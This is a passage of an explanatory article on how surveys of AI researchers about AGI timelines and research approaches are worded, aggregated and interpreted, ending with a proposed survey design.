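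Details like these get lost when people repeat the results. Sarma and colleagues write that the later date requires machines to be both capable of the work and in use across the economy. But both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption."

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable the milestone was within a given number of years. For machines doing every task, the first group's median answer was a 50% chance within 20 years, while the second group's was a 30% chance over the same period.

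Like AI researchers, members of the public give different answers depending on how they are asked. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, the way of asking changed their estimates of the extinction risk from AI almost a millionfold. The very low estimates came from people who had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

"Scaling" and "fundamental breakthrough" are at least as open to interpretation as "task" and "occupation". AI Impacts could measure the effect of its wording because it gave different versions of its questions to random groups. If a survey asks about breakthroughs in only one way, readers can't tell how much of the result comes from the phrasing.

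### How analysts combine the answers

In the AI Impacts survey, 2047 is the year in which respondents' mean probability of the milestone reached 50%, and no respondent had to name that year. Each gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers to show how the chance of the milestone grew over time, then took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year.

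Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tried other methods on the same data. He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, giving each question equal weight, and used the median instead of the mean. For example, if five people put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%, the mean is about 32% but the median is 5%.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
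|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The occupation date in the middle column comes from Adamczewski's recalculation, so it differs slightly from the published 2116. The year 2843 is so late because a minority of respondents gave full automation very little chance even in the distant future, which lowers the mean probability. It doesn't mean that a typical researcher expects to wait eight centuries.

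Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that his median of 2073 improves on AI Impacts' figure, and only moderate confidence in pooling the two questions. He is much more certain that a summary should show how far people disagree. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. When he looked at occupations alone, the answers for 2100 formed one large group near 0% and another near 100%, so their average describes almost no respondent's view.

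He also checked how 20 papers used the survey. Seven quoted at least one of the two dates. Six of these gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and the seventh gave both. Someone who knew the survey only through those six would probably think that researchers expected human-level machines around 2047, and wouldn't learn that another wording had moved the date into the next century.

### Why the breakthrough figures are not a trend

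The two surveys did not put the same question to the same kind of people, so the difference between AAAI's 76% and Cybernews's 52.4% may not reflect a sharp fall in scepticism about current methods. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the gap is nearly 24 points and the margin of error for the difference is only about 10 (√(3.8² + 9.6²)), but that margin doesn't account for differences in the questions or respondents.

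AAAI asked about scaling and Cybernews asked about a breakthrough, so someone who expects many modest improvements could say no to both. The apparent fall in scepticism also depends on how Cybernews's answers are grouped. Another 26.2% of its respondents said that current methods might be enough. Adding them to the 52.4% gives 78.6% who stopped short of saying that current methods are enough, slightly more than AAAI's 76%.

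AI Impacts has better evidence of change because it repeats its questions almost word for word. The year by which its respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. But the group surveyed changed in 2023, when AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues compared the answers from people who had published at the original two with the rest and found them very similar.

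To find out whether researchers have really become more confident in current methods, an organiser could ask a random half of a new sample AAAI's question and the other half Cybernews's. Any large difference between the halves would come from the wording. Comparing each half with the earlier survey that used the same question would show more clearly how opinion had changed, as long as the respondents were similar.

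### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Goertzel's claim was about what other people in his field thought, and researchers can be badly wrong about that. In the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) for their own opinions and for their guesses about everyone else's. Only 17% agreed that larger versions of existing techniques, using the resources likely to become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average respondents expected 47% to agree.

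Respondents may have overestimated support for scaling because its supporters were more visible. A company that trains a record-breaking model gets more attention than a researcher who doubts that the next model will solve everything. Respondents may also have treated the number of papers about large models as a measure of belief in scaling, although researchers can study a popular method without expecting it to solve every problem.

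The survey had its own non-response problem, because only 327 of the 6,323 people in its target group (about 5%) took part. The guess of 47% could be right about the whole group only if about 49% of the non-respondents agreed with the statement, nearly three times the share among respondents. That is possible but would be surprising. The survey also predates the release of ChatGPT, so neither the guess nor the survey's result is a good guide to opinion today.

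The result is a reason to be careful with any experienced researcher's impression of the field. Goertzel knew many people who worked on AGI, but the NLP researchers also knew their colleagues and still misjudged opinion on scaling by 30 points. The result doesn't show that he was wrong about the incremental path, since a person can judge opinion on one dispute much better than on another.

### A panel that answers more than once

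Most surveys take a new sample each time, so the results may change only because different people replied. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by surveying the same people each time. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, economists, company staff, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who estimated, in 2025 and again in spring 2026, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, where 8 stands for a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, these increases reflect changes of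 mind. But the full panel had more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, so at least a quarter of them are missing from the comparison, and those who stayed may differ from those who left.

The institute also had to correct its account of an early result. It had given the panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what share of panellists would choose each one as the closest match to the world at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as the experts' probability of rapid progress.

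The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose a panellist is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". She answers 23%, although she thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Another panellist might believe something very different, that there is a 23% chance everyone will choose it and a 77% chance nobody will. The average share he expects is also 23%.

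The institute changed the wording in its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Another problem, raised by a commenter on titotal's post, is that even the "slow" scenario describes a great deal of progress. A panellist who expects very little progress has no scenario that fits, and reading the descriptions might also raise her estimates.

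A later question avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities. In spring 2026 the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median expert put it at 80% and expected this to happen in 2050, if it happened at all. Under the question's demanding definition, an AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

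The panel's forecasts are detailed enough to check, and the first results suggest that the panel was too cautious about how fast AI improves. One question used METR's measure of the longest software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, so most of the increase expected over eight months had come in under three weeks.

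The panel's early forecast for FrontierMath looks worse. In 2025, only 23% of the experts expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest level.

Both cases involve tests that a computer can score, where progress has been especially fast. AI researchers have also expected progress too early. By 2023, the expected dates for 15 of 18 specific tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016 had moved later. None of this shows how well researchers can judge which route leads to AGI, because no route has led there yet.

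### Letters, money and daily work

More than 1,300 AI company employees signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier." Putting their names to a position that might annoy their employers shows more commitment than answering an anonymous survey.

But only people who agree with a letter sign it. If the companies had 13,000 employees, the signatures would show that at least 10% supported the letter. The others might disagree, support it privately, or never have seen it. In March 2023, tens of thousands of people signed a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. In AI Impacts' survey that October, slightly more respondents wanted faster progress than slower progress. Both results can be accurate, because many people can sign a letter even when the field is divided.

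Funding is weaker evidence of what researchers believe, because investors make most of the large decisions and don't need to think that a project will probably succeed. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 5% chance of returning 100 times her money and will otherwise fail. On average she expects to get back five times her investment, so she invests even though she thinks the company will probably fail. The $1.03 billion that AMI Labs raised shows that investors consider LeCun's approach worth betting on, but not that they, let alone AI researchers, expect it to beat language models.

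Money also affects what researchers do, which makes their work harder to interpret. Most AI research consists of building or changing a system, testing it and comparing the result with earlier ones. This is strong evidence that the field works by experiment, and Goertzel needs this kind of evidence because the agreement he claimed was implicit.

Many of these researchers aren't trying to build AGI, though, and people also choose projects they can finish before a grant or doctorate ends. A researcher might think the field badly needs a new theory and still work on small experiments because she can publish those.

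A researcher's career change can be better evidence of their beliefs than a survey answer, especially when the change is expensive. Silver and LeCun both left large companies to pursue their own designs, which is good evidence of what they believe. But few researchers can raise the money to do the same.

### A question that would measure it directly

To measure support for an incremental path, a survey would have to describe the path and offer real alternatives. It should avoid words such as "gradual" and "cautious", because few people would say that they preferred to be abrupt or reckless. It also has to separate people who want AGI from people who are only advising those who will build it anyway, which GovAI's statements did not do. The questions might read:

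> In this survey, AGI means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person.
>
> **1. Should anyone try to build AGI?**
>
> - Yes, starting now
> - Yes, but only once certain conditions have been met
> - No
> - I don't know
>
> **2. Suppose an organisation has decided to build AGI. Which approach would you most want it to take?**
>
> - Build a series of working systems, and use tests of each one to decide what to build next
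> - Develop a theory of how AGI would behave and how to control it, and build powerful systems only after that
> - Design a complete system and build it as a single project, without relying on tests of partial versions
> - Another approach (please describe it)
> - I don't know

A third question would repeat the choices in the second but ask which approach is most likely to succeed. Someone might think building in steps is the quickest way to AGI and, for that reason, want developers to settle the theory first. Separate questions would ask whether to release each system to the public and whether safety methods that work on one system will work on a stronger one. Respondents should also estimate how many of their colleagues would choose each answer, as respondents to the NLP Metasurvey did.

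The organisers should put the first three approaches in random order and try at least two wordings on randomly assigned groups. Before they send out thousands of invitations, they should ask a few researchers to think aloud as they answer, which is how AI Impacts tests its own questions. This could reveal, for example, that one researcher takes "a series of working systems" to mean products on sale, while another includes models that never leave the laboratory.

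At a 15% response rate, the organisers would need to invite 4,000 researchers to get about 600 replies, which would keep the margin of sampling error to 4 points or less. They could then choose a few hundred of the non-respondents at random and offer them much more money to reply. If 60% of that group replied, they could represent 60% of all the non-respondents. The share of invited researchers whose opinions remained unknown would fall from 85% to 34%, apart from some extra sampling error. The range of possible results would still be wide, but a large majority among those who replied could still imply a majority of everyone invited. If 80% of the people who replied in each round chose the first approach, at least 53% of everyone invited would support it, even if everybody who refused twice preferred something else.
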